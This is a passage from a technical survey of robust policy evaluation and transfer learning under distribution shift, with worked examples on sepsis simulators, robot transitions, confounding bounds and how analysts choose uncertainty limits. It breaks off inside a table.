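| 1 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 0.079 | 0.229 | 0.076 |

The combined estimator is the most accurate in every row, but its advantage over the fitted values is large only at Λ = 1, where the environment doesn't change. For larger Λ, most of the error is probably downward bias from imperfect fitting, which the correction only partly removes. The researchers had already tried to offset this bias by fitting the components five times on each dataset and reporting the 80th percentile of the estimates. The experiment didn't measure how often the confidence limits held.

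The second experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment that other researchers had trained on intensive care records. The reward for each step is 0 if the patient dies, 1 if the patient recovers and 0.5 if treatment continues. After each death or recovery, a new patient follows. The policy under evaluation was deliberately undertrained to resemble a risky new proposal.

| Λ | Fitted values only | Visit ratios only | Combined estimator |
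|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 | 0.386 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.381 | 0.287 | 0.338 |

The true value at Λ = 1 is 0.532, which the combined estimator matches. The true bounds for the other rows are unknown. The visit ratios alone are unreliable because their estimate rises from Λ = 1 to Λ = 2. A worst case cannot improve when the adversary gets more freedom. The combined estimates suggest that the policy would withstand a doubling of transition probabilities but not a quadrupling. At 0.338, deaths would have to exceed recoveries by about a third of all steps, after discounting. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether shifts of that size are reasonable. Repeated fits to the same data at Λ = 4 varied by about 0.09 in either direction.

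### Hidden factors that last

When hidden confounding is the reason for the ratio limit, the recursion requires a new, independent hidden factor at each step. In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) give an acute flare of symptoms as an example that fits this assumption and chronic frailty as one that does not. A frail patient is worse off at every stage, and her records do not show why.

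Bounds on a policy's value can become useless when hidden factors affect many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a small amount of confounding at every decision can heavily bias an evaluation. If a hidden factor can change the weight of each decision by a factor of 1.5, it can change the weight of a ten-decision history by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such bounds widen exponentially and become uninformative after more than a handful of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues get usable bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision, such as the first choice of treatment.

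With independent factors, the observed states still form a Markov process. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) uses this to compute worst-case values by robust dynamic programming. Alvarez and Ferrando show that this assumption about duration can replace the ratio limit. Suppose the company offered a discount to 80% of its customers in each period, and 10% of those who received the offer cancelled. If everyone had received it, at least 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% would have cancelled. The other 20% might all have stayed or all have cancelled, so the cancellation rate lies between 8% and 28%, and the value of always offering the discount lies between 3.6 and 12.5.

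Alvarez and Ferrando prove that combining such intervals backwards from the last stage gives sharp bounds for any fixed number of stages. The intervals are narrow for common actions and wide for rare ones. The theory assumes the source distribution is known exactly, so it does not allow for sampling error.

### Actions that the data rarely contain

A ratio limit provides no useful information about a state and action that never occur together in the source. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how much this matters in ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark MDP built from hospital records, with 713 states and 25 actions. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-action pairs occur often enough in the records to estimate their transitions. By default, any other action has the average transition probabilities of the common actions in the same state.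 In an alternative setting, it leads to the patient's death.

The second assumption always gives a lower bound on survival. The first gives an upper bound if rare actions are no better than the average of the common ones. Without that condition, the upper bound is the lower bound plus the probability that the policy ever takes a rare action.

| Policy | Chance of ever taking a rare action | Lower bound on survival | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
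|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common actions | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A learned policy | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| The clinicians' policy | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random actions | 0.989 | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the default setting, acting at random looks about as good as following the clinicians, but that result comes almost entirely from the assumption about rare actions. Alif and colleagues also compared pairs of policies produced by 20 learning methods. Where at least one policy in the pair might take a rare action, the bounds showed which was better in only 6.6% of cases without any assumption. This rose to 46.3% assuming rare actions had no hidden benefit, but only to 24.9% assuming they had a tenth of the largest possible benefit.

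These bounds treat the estimated transitions of common actions as exact. In a different sepsis simulator with known dynamics, none of 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong with the true transitions for common actions, but about one in ten was wrong with estimated transitions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) allows for this error by putting an interval around each estimated transition probability. In its tests, the resulting bounds consistently contained the policy's true value and tightened as the data grew.

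### A ball for sampling error only

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) also computes the lowest and highest values of a policy over a divergence ball, but for a different purpose. It starts from the balance condition on state visits. In the subscription example, the expected number of periods N must equal the first period plus those that follow a renewal, so N = 1 + 0.9N and N = 10. With many states, there is one such condition for each state and action. CoinDICE makes the problem manageable by replacing these conditions with conditions on the averages of chosen features. If the features cannot represent the policy's action values well, the computed value is too high, by at most twice the largest error of the best approximation.

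The method then reweights the recorded transitions within a ball of radius ξ/n around the data and finds the smallest and largest policy values that satisfy the conditions. Setting ξ to 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, gives a 95% confidence interval in large samples, regardless of the number of features.

Suppose the company has records of 1,000 periods, of which 100 ended in cancellation. A chi-square ball of radius 0.00384 allows cancellation rates between 0.081 and 0.119, and values between 8.4 and 12.3. This is nearly the same interval as the one from market research, but it shrinks as the company collects more data. With 100,000 periods and the same share of cancellations, it runs from 9.8 to 10.2. If the cancellation rate in the new market is 0.2, the true value there is 5. Both chi-square intervals exclude this value, and more data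 from the old market move the lower end further above it. The interval for Λ = 2 contains 5 and stays at 5 to 20 however much data the company collects.

In Dai and colleagues' simulations, the method's intervals for a policy's value were narrower than those of older methods and contained the true value at closer to the intended rate. The older methods multiply one weight per step, which makes them very noisy over long sequences. The method's coverage was worse on a continuous control task with a neural network, probably because the optimisation did not reach the exact solution.

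### A single decision

If each case involves only one decision, the problem is a *contextual bandit*. A website, for instance, has facts about a visitor (the context), chooses an offer and records the response to that offer alone. There are no later states, so errors do not accumulate. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes itself as the first work to evaluate and learn policies robustly from such data when the environment may change.

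Both the mix of contexts and the rewards can shift. Suppose half of a company's visitors are new, and an offer policy earns an average of 0.6 from new visitors and 0.8 from returning ones, so its value is 0.7. If the share of new visitors may rise to 70% and each group's average reward may fall by 0.1, the worst case is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the company knows that the mix will not change, the worst case is 0.60. An analyst could not use that knowledge so directly with a single ball around the joint distribution.

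*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses separate uncertainty sets for contexts and rewards, based on the cost of moving probability mass. The method chooses the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its worst-case value. The chosen policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks like 1/√n, but the constant is larger if the data rarely contain the best policy's actions in the contexts that the worst case emphasises. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and Yue, 2024) considers changes in both the contexts and the policy, and uses robust regression to predict rewards where the old data are sparse.

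Hidden selection is a third source of uncertainty. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply Tan's model to it in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. They derive explicit formulas for a policy's worst-case average outcome and worst-case improvement, then choose the policy that maximises one of them.

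## Transfer between environments: side information in estimating the target's dynamics

Robust reinforcement learning usually centres its uncertainty set on the kernel that produced the data, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An analyst with even a few transitions from the target can instead centre the set on an estimate of the target's kernel. Awad and colleagues do this for a source and target that differ only in their transition kernels. They estimate the target's kernel from a small sample of target transitions and side information about how it relates to the source's. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over a ball of kernels around that estimate.

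### A constrained estimate

For a given state and action, let N(s′) be the number of observed target transitions that led to state s′. The *maximum likelihood* estimate is the distribution q under which the observed transitions are most probable, which means the one with the largest sum of N(s′)·log q(s′). Without side information, it equals the observed frequencies. Awad and colleagues search only among distributions q that fit the side information, which can take four forms:

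- a limit on the distance between q and the source's distribution, in total variation or Wasserstein distance
- a limit on how far the average of a chosen feature under q may be from its average in the source
- a limit on the density ratio of q to the source, either the same for all next states or set separately for each
- a family of distributions with d parameters, of which the source and target share all but d₀

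If the target data contain no example of some state and action, the estimate falls back on the source's distribution or a uniform one.

Suppose a robot trained in a simulator is commanded to move forward in a real warehouse. It stays where it is with probability 0.5, advances one cell with probability 0.3 and advances two cells with probability 0.2. In ten trials, it stays put six times, advances one cell three times and advances two cells once. Its average advance over many commands, recorded in its odometer log, is 0.7 cells. Any distribution with that average assigns probabilities (0.3 + t, 0.7 − 2t, t) to advances of zero, one and two cells, and the ten trials are most probable when t is about 0.18.

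| Centre of the ball | Stays, one cell, two cells | Distance to the target | Worst-case average advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Constrained estimate | 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The last column uses total variation balls just large enough to contain the target, which has an average of 0.70. The constrained estimate is closest to the target, so it needs the smallest ball and gives the best guarantee.

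However, the ball around the constrained estimate still contains distributions with an average advance of 0.62, although the analyst knows that the average is 0.70. The side information improves the centre, which permits a smaller radius, but it doesn't restrict the adversary inside the ball. The analyst could also require every candidate target to reproduce the known averages, as in the earlier sections. Each constraint concerns a single state and action, so the set would stay rectangular and the robust Bellman recursion would still work, with a small linear programme at each step. The worst-case average advance would be 0.70, and the highest probability of staying put would fall from 0.52 to 0.50.

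### From estimation error to the value of a policy

Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the estimated and true next-state distributions, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). For any fixed policy, let D be the largest difference, over all states, between its worst-case value over a ball around the estimate and its worst-case value over a ball of the same radius around the target.

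One step of the robust Bellman recursion splits this difference into two parts. The next states have different values in the two calculations, which contributes at most γD. The balls also have different centres. The absolute differences between the two centres' probabilities sum to at most 2δ, and each multiplies a value of at most 1/(1 − γ), so this contributes at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). Therefore

D ≤ γD + 2γδ/(1 − γ), which gives D ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ)² ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ)².

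Because this holds for every policy, the highest worst-case value around the estimate is within 2δ/(1 − γ)² of the highest around the target. The chosen policy's worst-case value can also fall by up to 2δ/(1 − γ)² when the ball is centered on the target instead of the estimate. Its worst-case value around the target is therefore at most 4δ/(1 − γ)² below that of the best policy.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 4, and the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 400 and the largest possible value is 100, so the bound is vacuous. A more careful argument halves both constants, because moving a probability of δ between values that differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) changes their average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The resulting bound of 200 is still vacuous. The original bound, as a share of the largest possible value, is 4δ/(1 − γ). If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes ten times longer,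 the estimation error must be ten times smaller to compensate, which takes about a hundred times as much data.

Awad and colleagues also derive a bound with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). They measure shift with a Wasserstein distance in which the distance between two states is the difference between their values, so moving probability between equally good states doesn't count as shift. Suppose the target is within β of the source by this measure, and the estimate is required to be as well. The estimate and the target are then at most 2β apart, the recursion becomes D ≤ γD + 2γβ, and the policy's loss is at most 4γβ/(1 − γ). With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 39.6 out of 100. But β is in units of value, so it will often grow with the horizon too. The distance also depends on values in the target, which the analyst doesn't know, so Awad and colleagues substitute values from the source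 and multiply the bound by a factor for the mismatch.

This second bound does not use the target data. The source is within β of the target, so keeping the ball around the source would give a bound of 2γβ/(1 − γ), half as large. Likewise, under an ordinary distance limit d, the estimate can be up to 2d from the target, while the source is at most d away. Moving the centre is worthwhile only if the target data bring the estimate closer to the target than these limits guarantee.

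### What a known average is worth

The *Cramér–Rao bound* is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can have. For the probability p of a single outcome, it is p(1 − p)/n with n observations. Awad and colleagues calculate how much the bound falls when the analyst knows the mean of a feature exactly. If the feature has value φ for that outcome, and mean m and variance v over all outcomes, the bound falls by p²(φ − m)²/(nv).

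For the robot, the feature is the number of cells advanced, with values 0, 1 and 2. Its mean is 0.7 and its variance is 0.61.

| Outcome | Variance bound from the trials alone | With the average known |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0.25/n | 0.05/n |
| One cell | 0.21/n | 0.20/n |
| Two cells | 0.16/n | 0.05/n |
| Sum | 0.62/n | 0.30/n |

Knowing the average reduces uncertainty slightly more than doubling the number of trials does. It helps little with the middle outcome, whose feature value is close to the average, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about that outcome.

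### Why the gain can fade

The Cramér–Rao calculation assumes the analyst knows the average exactly, but the constrained estimator needs only a limit on it. Suppose the robot's operator knows only that the average advance is at most 0.9 cells. Ten trials will give an average above 0.9 about 16% of the time, and the limit then lowers the estimated average. With 100 trials, this happens about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, the limit has no effect and the estimate equals the observed frequencies.

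The proof by Awad and colleagues that their estimate converges to the target assumes that the target lies strictly inside the distance, moment and ratio limits. With enough data, the observed frequencies also lie inside these limits, so the constrained estimate equals the unconstrained one. Under that assumption, the side information helps only in small samples.

The constrained estimate converges to the target as long as the target is one of the allowed distributions, even if it isn't strictly inside the limits. The estimate then fits the data at least as well as the target does, so it must approach the target as the observed frequencies do. If the target lies exactly on a limit, the gain also persists in large samples. For example, with a limit of 0.7 on the robot's average advance, about half of all large samples would violate the limit, and the expected total squared error would be about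 0.46/n, halfway between the two sums in the table.

A constraint that excludes the target's true distribution causes an error that more data cannot remove. If the odometer were faulty and showed an average of 0.9, the constrained estimate would converge to a distribution about 0.10 from the true one in total variation. The observed frequencies would still converge to the true distribution because they do not depend on the odometer.

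The guarantee for shared parameters has a gap. Awad and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between two members of the family is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute differences between their parameters. They choose a radius proportional to √(d₀/n) and conclude that the policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks at that rate instead of √(d/n). If two of four parameters are shared, the radius is 29% smaller, a reduction that would otherwise require twice as much data.

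The proof justifies the radius by citing the consistency of maximum likelihood, which means only that the error eventually vanishes. A radius also requires knowing how fast, and establishing a rate would need further conditions, such as data that are informative about every free parameter. An appendix to the same paper gives the rate as d₀/√n, which fits the assumption better. If each of d₀ parameters has an error of about 1/√n, their absolute errors add up to about d₀/√n, while √(d₀/n) is the Euclidean length of the error. The two differ by a factor of 1.4 for 2 free parameters and a factor of 10 for 100. The theorem also omits the factor of 4 from the earlier value bound, but this doesn't affect the rate. The radius contains an unspecified constant, so a user could not compute it.

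### Six environments with limits taken from the answer

Awad and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning problems. Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Taxi take place on small grids. CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum are control problems with continuous states, which the researchers divided into 144 to 240 cells. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 10,000, and each result is an average over 20 runs. The researchers call these sizes "per-pair", but also describe drawing that many state-action pairs in total. If the sizes are totals, even the largest CartPole sample has only about 21 transitions for each of the task's 480 pairs.

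They trained and evaluated policies first with a radius of 0 and then 0.1. The evaluation used a ball of the same radius around the true target, so the 0.1 represents further disturbances after deployment. The experiments therefore did not test whether a ball around the estimate contained the target.

Estimates that used side information were clearly better than those based on the observed frequencies alone, even when both started from the source kernel. Limits on the density ratio of each next state worked best, and also outperformed four existing methods, one of which was given the true density ratios as weights. A ball around the source, enlarged to include the target, gave poor policies.

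The researchers set these limits using the true target. The distance, moment and common ratio limits equalled the true values, so the target was on the boundary, where the consistency proof doesn't apply and where a limit helps most. The limit for each next state was the true density ratio plus 1. Anyone who knew this could subtract 1, multiply by the source probabilities and recover the target without any data. An estimator that treats these values only as limits doesn't do this, but it still gets far more information than a user is likely to have.

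The control tasks also have little to do with control. For each state and action, the researchers picked two next states at random. After normalisation, the source moves to them with probabilities of about 0.10 and 0.40, the target swaps these two probabilities, and the remaining half is spread evenly over all other states. Pushing the cart left or right in this version of CartPole therefore has no physical relation to where it goes. The construction suits the winning method because, with five observations, a single visit to one of the other 238 states gives that state an observed frequency of 20%, whereas the individual ratio limits cap its estimated probability at about 0.4%.

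In the grid tasks, the shift reverses the odds of the agent moving in its chosen direction rather than the opposite one. A shift this large puts any method centred on the source at a disadvantage.

A separate CartPole experiment tested shared parameters, with d = 4 and d₀ = 2. The constrained estimate consistently led to better policies than the estimate without side information. But the paper defines the estimate without side information as the observed frequencies, which have 239 free probabilities when there are 240 next states. The experiment therefore seems to compare two unknowns with 239 rather than with four. All of these results measure the value of nearly perfect side information, and none of the experiments used a wrong limit.

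### How much a distance limit can save

In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that has source data and can also explore the target. They prove that, in the worst case, knowing a limit on the distance between source and target reduces the target data the agent needs by at most a constant factor. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of H³SA/ε² target samples, with or without the source data.

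This holds even for very small distances. For episodes of 20 steps and ε = 0.02, it applies to any total variation limit of 0.0024 or more. The targets inside such a limit can still differ in ways that affect which policy is best, and the analyst can tell them apart only with target data. This is another case where a limit with some slack stops helping once the analyst wants high accuracy.

Qu and colleagues do reduce the number of samples needed, using side information that rules out small shifts rather than the large ones a distance limit rules out. They assume that each next-state distribution is either unchanged or has changed by at least some known amount. The agent can then find out which state-action pairs changed, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on ε, and rely on the source data for the other pairs. The main term in the sample size is multiplied by the share of pairs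 that changed, so it falls by a factor of about five if 12 of 64 pairs changed.

On a grid with 16 states, the method learned the best policy from about a million target samples, faster than a method that used no source data. When it was set to assume that changes were at least 0.45 but the true minimum was between 0.05 and 0.4, its policies were only slightly worse.

Other papers also assume that most of the environment stays the same. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) models each kernel as the sum of a simple core, which source and target share, and a correction, and assumes that the two corrections differ in only a few entries. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first estimates transition densities from the plentiful source data, then uses the target data to correct the bias.

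### Several sources and no target data

Without target data, the uncertainty set has to stay around the source. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known limit on the distance between the target and each of several sources. George Atia and Yue Wang worked on both this paper and the one by Awad and colleagues.

Their argument starts from any function f(π) that never exceeds the true target value of a policy π. The policy that maximises f has a true value at least as large as the maximum of f, which is at least the value of f at the truly best policy. Its loss relative to the best policy is therefore no larger than the gap between f and the true value at the best policy. Raising f without letting it exceed the true value can only improve this guarantee.

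With several sources, Zhang and colleagues compute an action's worst-case value over each source's ball and keep the highest. Each value is a lower bound on the action's value in the target, so the highest is too. Adding a source can raise this bound but not lower it, even if the source is very different from the target. They also list intersecting the balls as an option, but this may require the sources to share their models or data, which their distributed setting avoids.

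In one test, a robot can search for empty cans at the risk of draining its battery, or wait for someone to bring it one. A search succeeded with probability between 0.85 and 0.9 in seven sources but only 0.1 in the target. The robust policies tended to wait, while the non-robust ones searched and did badly. The radius was 0.8, exactly the distance from the most optimistic possible source to the target. An analyst who believed the sources were similar to the target would have chosen a much smaller radius, and the guarantee would have failed. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) criticises robust methods in general because choosing an uncertainty set in advance assumes knowledge of the shift.

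### Letting target data set the width

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, use target data to determine both where the uncertainty set lies and how wide it is. They first trained a simulated one-legged robot with an existing method, using data from the target and from a source with restricted joints. When they then disturbed the target's joints, performance fell by 40.9% under a medium disturbance and 72.4% under a strong one. The drops were larger with only a tenth of the target data. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) uses the same 10% share in its benchmark and 5,000 target transitions in a harder version.

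Their own method applies an ordinary Bellman update to each target transition. For a source transition, it replaces the recorded next state with predictions from several neural networks fitted to the target data, and uses the prediction with the lowest value. The uncertainty set is therefore wide where the predictions differ. Its size adapts to the data without a radius chosen in advance, but networks trained on the same few transitions can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

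In robotics, a common alternative is *domain randomisation*, which trains a policy in many simulators with different parameters, such as mass and friction. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that fits a normal distribution over these parameters to real data by maximum likelihood. They prove that this distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the amount of data grows, assuming that the real system is one of the simulators and that no other distribution over parameters implies the same transitions. The result gives no convergence rate, so it cannot be used to set the radius of an uncertainty set for a given sample size.

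When the distribution collapses, the policy also loses the protection it gained from training on varied simulators. It can then fail if the real system differs in a way that no parameter describes. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this kind of adaptation is limited to the parameters someone chose to vary.

Experience with real robots supports improving the centre of the uncertainty set first. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which randomising the dynamics was not enough to transfer a walking policy to a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to build a better model of the robot's actuators, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty.

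### Testing the policy instead of the model

An analyst who can collect data in the target can also avoid estimating its kernel. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, assume that a safe policy is already running in the real environment. Their method uses that policy's trajectories to test whether a replacement obtained from a simulator would keep an expected cost, such as the discounted number of collisions, below a set limit.

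The test weights each recorded cost by how much more likely the new policy was than the old one to take the actions that led to it. The weighted costs have the same average as the costs the new policy would incur in the real environment. These weights compare two known policies instead of two environments, so the analyst can compute them without knowing anything about the shift. She deploys the new policy only if an upper confidence limit on its average cost is acceptable. A bad simulator makes the test slower to pass but doesn't invalidate it.

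Tangri and Calliess divide the allowed probability of error among successive tests so that the guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of replacements. In three simulated tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, the method stayed within its overall error limit of 10% and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that trained directly in the target earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

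They also bound the difference between a policy's cost in the simulator and in reality, to show how simulator quality affects the amount of data a test needs. Like the bounds of Awad and colleagues, this bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², but it uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator instead of the largest error anywhere. If costs are at most 1, the starting states match and the average error is 0.01, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 99 out of a possible 100. The safety test itself does not depend on this bound. It requires a known cap on the weights, so the old and new policies must be similar enough to keep the weights within it. It also requires the real dynamics to stay fixed, so a robot whose joints wear out after the test could exceed the cost limit even though its policy passed.

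## Where the limits come from, and whether real shifts respect them

Awad and colleagues took the limits in their experiments from the true target. In practice, an analyst has to get them from another source, and how far the resulting bound can be trusted depends largely on that source.

### Surveys, tolerances, past shifts and annotators

Statistical offices usually publish an average with its sampling error, so the analyst can put an interval around it. She still has to judge whether the figure describes the right population. For example, a census gives the age mix of a district, but hospital patients tend to be older than the people who live nearby.

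In engineering, a limit can come from a tolerance. Suppose a simulator computes each outcome from a setting θ and random noise, and with the noise held fixed, changing θ changes the outcome by at most L times as much. If the real setting is within ε of the simulated one, each simulated outcome is within Lε of the real outcome with the same noise, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most Lε. For example, if metal rods lengthen by at most 0.02 mm per degree and a new factory's temperature is within 5 degrees of the old one's, the radius Lε is 0.1 mm. The analyst can measure the temperature, but L comes from the model, and the radius doesn't account for effects the model leaves out, such as a worn cutting blade.

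Past shifts can also set a limit. Suppose a company has installed a model at 19 hospitals and measured how far each hospital's data was from the source data. If the twentieth hospital is equally likely to hold any rank among the twenty distances, it exceeds the previous maximum with probability 1/20, so the largest past distance is a limit with 95% confidence. This reasoning fails if the company started with the hospitals whose data was most like the source data.

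When a hidden factor may have influenced who got treated, analysts often judge its possible strength by comparing it with measured factors. They leave out one recorded characteristic at a time and see how much people's estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out blood pressure typically changed the odds by 30%, a hidden factor of similar importance would call for Λ of about 1.3. In the catheter study, the evidence of harm disappeared at 1.12. This gives a sense of scale but no guarantee, because the hidden factor could be stronger than any recorded one.

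When people assign the labels, the analyst can measure how much they disagree. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) assume that the target's labels come from one of several known annotators or a mixture of them. If the input distribution stays the same, the largest total variation distance between two candidate targets equals the highest disagreement rate between any two annotators. For example, if three radiologists label the same scans and the pairs disagree on 5%, 8% and 12% of them, a model's error rate can vary by at most 12 percentage points across the candidate targets.

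A change in the inputs can raise that limit. Suppose two radiologists disagree on 2% of clear scans and 30% of blurred ones. They would disagree on 4.8% of all scans at a hospital where 10% are blurred, and on 16% at a hospital where 50% are blurred.

### What a target sample can confirm

With a few hundred target cases, an analyst can estimate an average and its margin of error, but she cannot do the same for the maximum of a density ratio. Suppose 99.9% of target cases follow the source distribution, and the other 0.1% are all of a kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 source cases. The density ratio for that kind is about 101. But 61% of samples of 500 target cases contain no cases from that 0.1%, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the source. If both shares are smaller, an even larger ratio can go undetected in an even larger sample. To confirm a limit such as w ≤ 2, the analyst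 must therefore make a further assumption, for instance that the ratio is constant within each of a few large groups.

She can still show that a limit is too low. If a group's share of the target is r times its share of the source, the ratio must reach at least r somewhere in that group. For younger patients at the second hospital, r is 1.6, so any limit below 1.6 is too low and would leave the set of candidates empty.

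A bound on a divergence limits the ratio on average instead of everywhere. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, point out that a hidden factor can have a modest influence on average but an unlimited one in rare cases. In that situation no finite Λ is correct, even though the divergence may be small. They suggest estimating an upper limit on the divergence from a small labelled target sample. Without target labels, they advise computing results for a range of limits and letting the user weigh protection against precision. This shows how conclusions depend on the limit, but it doesn't determine which limit is right. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note more generally that building a set that contains the true distribution from finite data usually requires additional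 assumptions.

### Several estimated constraints at once

In the two-hospital example, the combined bound is the target's share of patients over 65 plus twice the source's share of younger patients with errors. Suppose the analyst estimates the target share as 0.20 from a survey of 1,000 patients at the second hospital, and the source share as 0.05 from 1,000 source records. She accepts a 5% chance of reporting a bound that is too low and allots 2.5% to each estimate. The upper confidence limits are 0.225 and 0.064, so she reports about 0.35 instead of 0.30. As with the intersected Wasserstein balls, the chance that at least one limit is too low is at most 5%, however the two errors are related.

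Because these two samples are independent, the analyst could instead combine their standard errors, which gives 0.33. Splitting the error probability is slightly more conservative, but it also works for averages from a single survey whose correlations are unpublished. With ten averages, each two-sided interval extends 2.81 standard errors on each side of its estimate instead of 1.96. She may split the 5% unequally, giving more to averages with a large multiplier and a large standard error, as long as she decides this before seeing the data.

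The 5% doesn't cover the ratio limit of 2, which is an assumption and so has no sampling error. More precise averages don't remove the need for this limit. Blanchet and colleagues point out that a set defined only by means and covariances contains distributions far from the true one, however tight the tolerances.

### The cost of a false constraint

As the first section showed, the combined bound of 0.30 is too low by 0.05 if the true share of patients over 65 is 0.25 instead of 0.20. If the true share is below 0.20, the bound is still valid but looser than necessary.

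To see the effect of a false ratio limit, consider a target with these shares of patients.

| | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or younger | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Over 65 | 0 | 0.20 |

The age share is right, but younger patients with errors are three times as common as in the source, which breaks the ratio limit. The error rate is 0.35, above the combined bound of 0.30 but below the 0.40 that follows from the ratio limit alone. The chi-square and total variation balls from the first section don't contain this target either, yet the error rate is below their bounds of 0.44 and 0.50. These three bounds hold despite their false assumptions because they are loose. An analyst who had assumed covariate shift would have reported 0.14.

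The derivation of the combined bound also gives the size of the damage. Where w exceeds B, the case-by-case comparison falls short by (w − B) times the uncovered loss, so

E_P[ℓ] ≤ reported bound + E_Q[(w − B)+ · (ℓ − λ·g)+].

Younger patients with errors make up 0.15 of this target, where the limit allows 0.10, and their uncovered loss is 1. The correction is therefore 0.05, which accounts for the whole excess. For a yes-or-no loss and the same multipliers, the rare kind of case with a ratio of 101 could add only about 0.001. The correction depends on how much of the target lies beyond the limit, so an extreme ratio that affects few target cases adds little. It could be large if the target contains many kinds of case that are each too rare in the sample to notice.

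A wrong radius also affects training. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the target loss of a model trained with a Wasserstein ball. One term in the bound is proportional to the distance between the target and the nearest distribution in the ball, so it shrinks as the radius grows and vanishes once the ball contains the target. Another term, the loss added by caution, grows with the radius. They compare this method with robust satisficing, which limits how fast the loss may grow with distance instead of fixing a radius. The ball is preferable when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Satisficing can be better when she knows the direction, such as rising demand, but badly underestimates the size.

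### What changes in real data

Whether the input averages in a census are enough depends on whether real shifts are mostly changes in the inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. In 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, a change in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs accounted for more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which this was the main cause.) The table gives their selected examples. Its last column measures how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy across 22 algorithms, each with many settings, where 1 is a perfect linear fit.

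| Task, source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Part due to outcome given inputs | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
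| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by changing the age mix within California. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only in the two shifts driven mainly by inputs.

To divide the drop, they compared outcomes on inputs common in both places, weighting each input by pq/(p + q), where p and q are its source and target frequencies. Suppose the model's error rate doubles in both age groups at the second hospital, to 20% and 60%. Younger patients get 0.68 of the total weight and older patients get 0.32.

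| Age mix | Error rates by age | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.200 |
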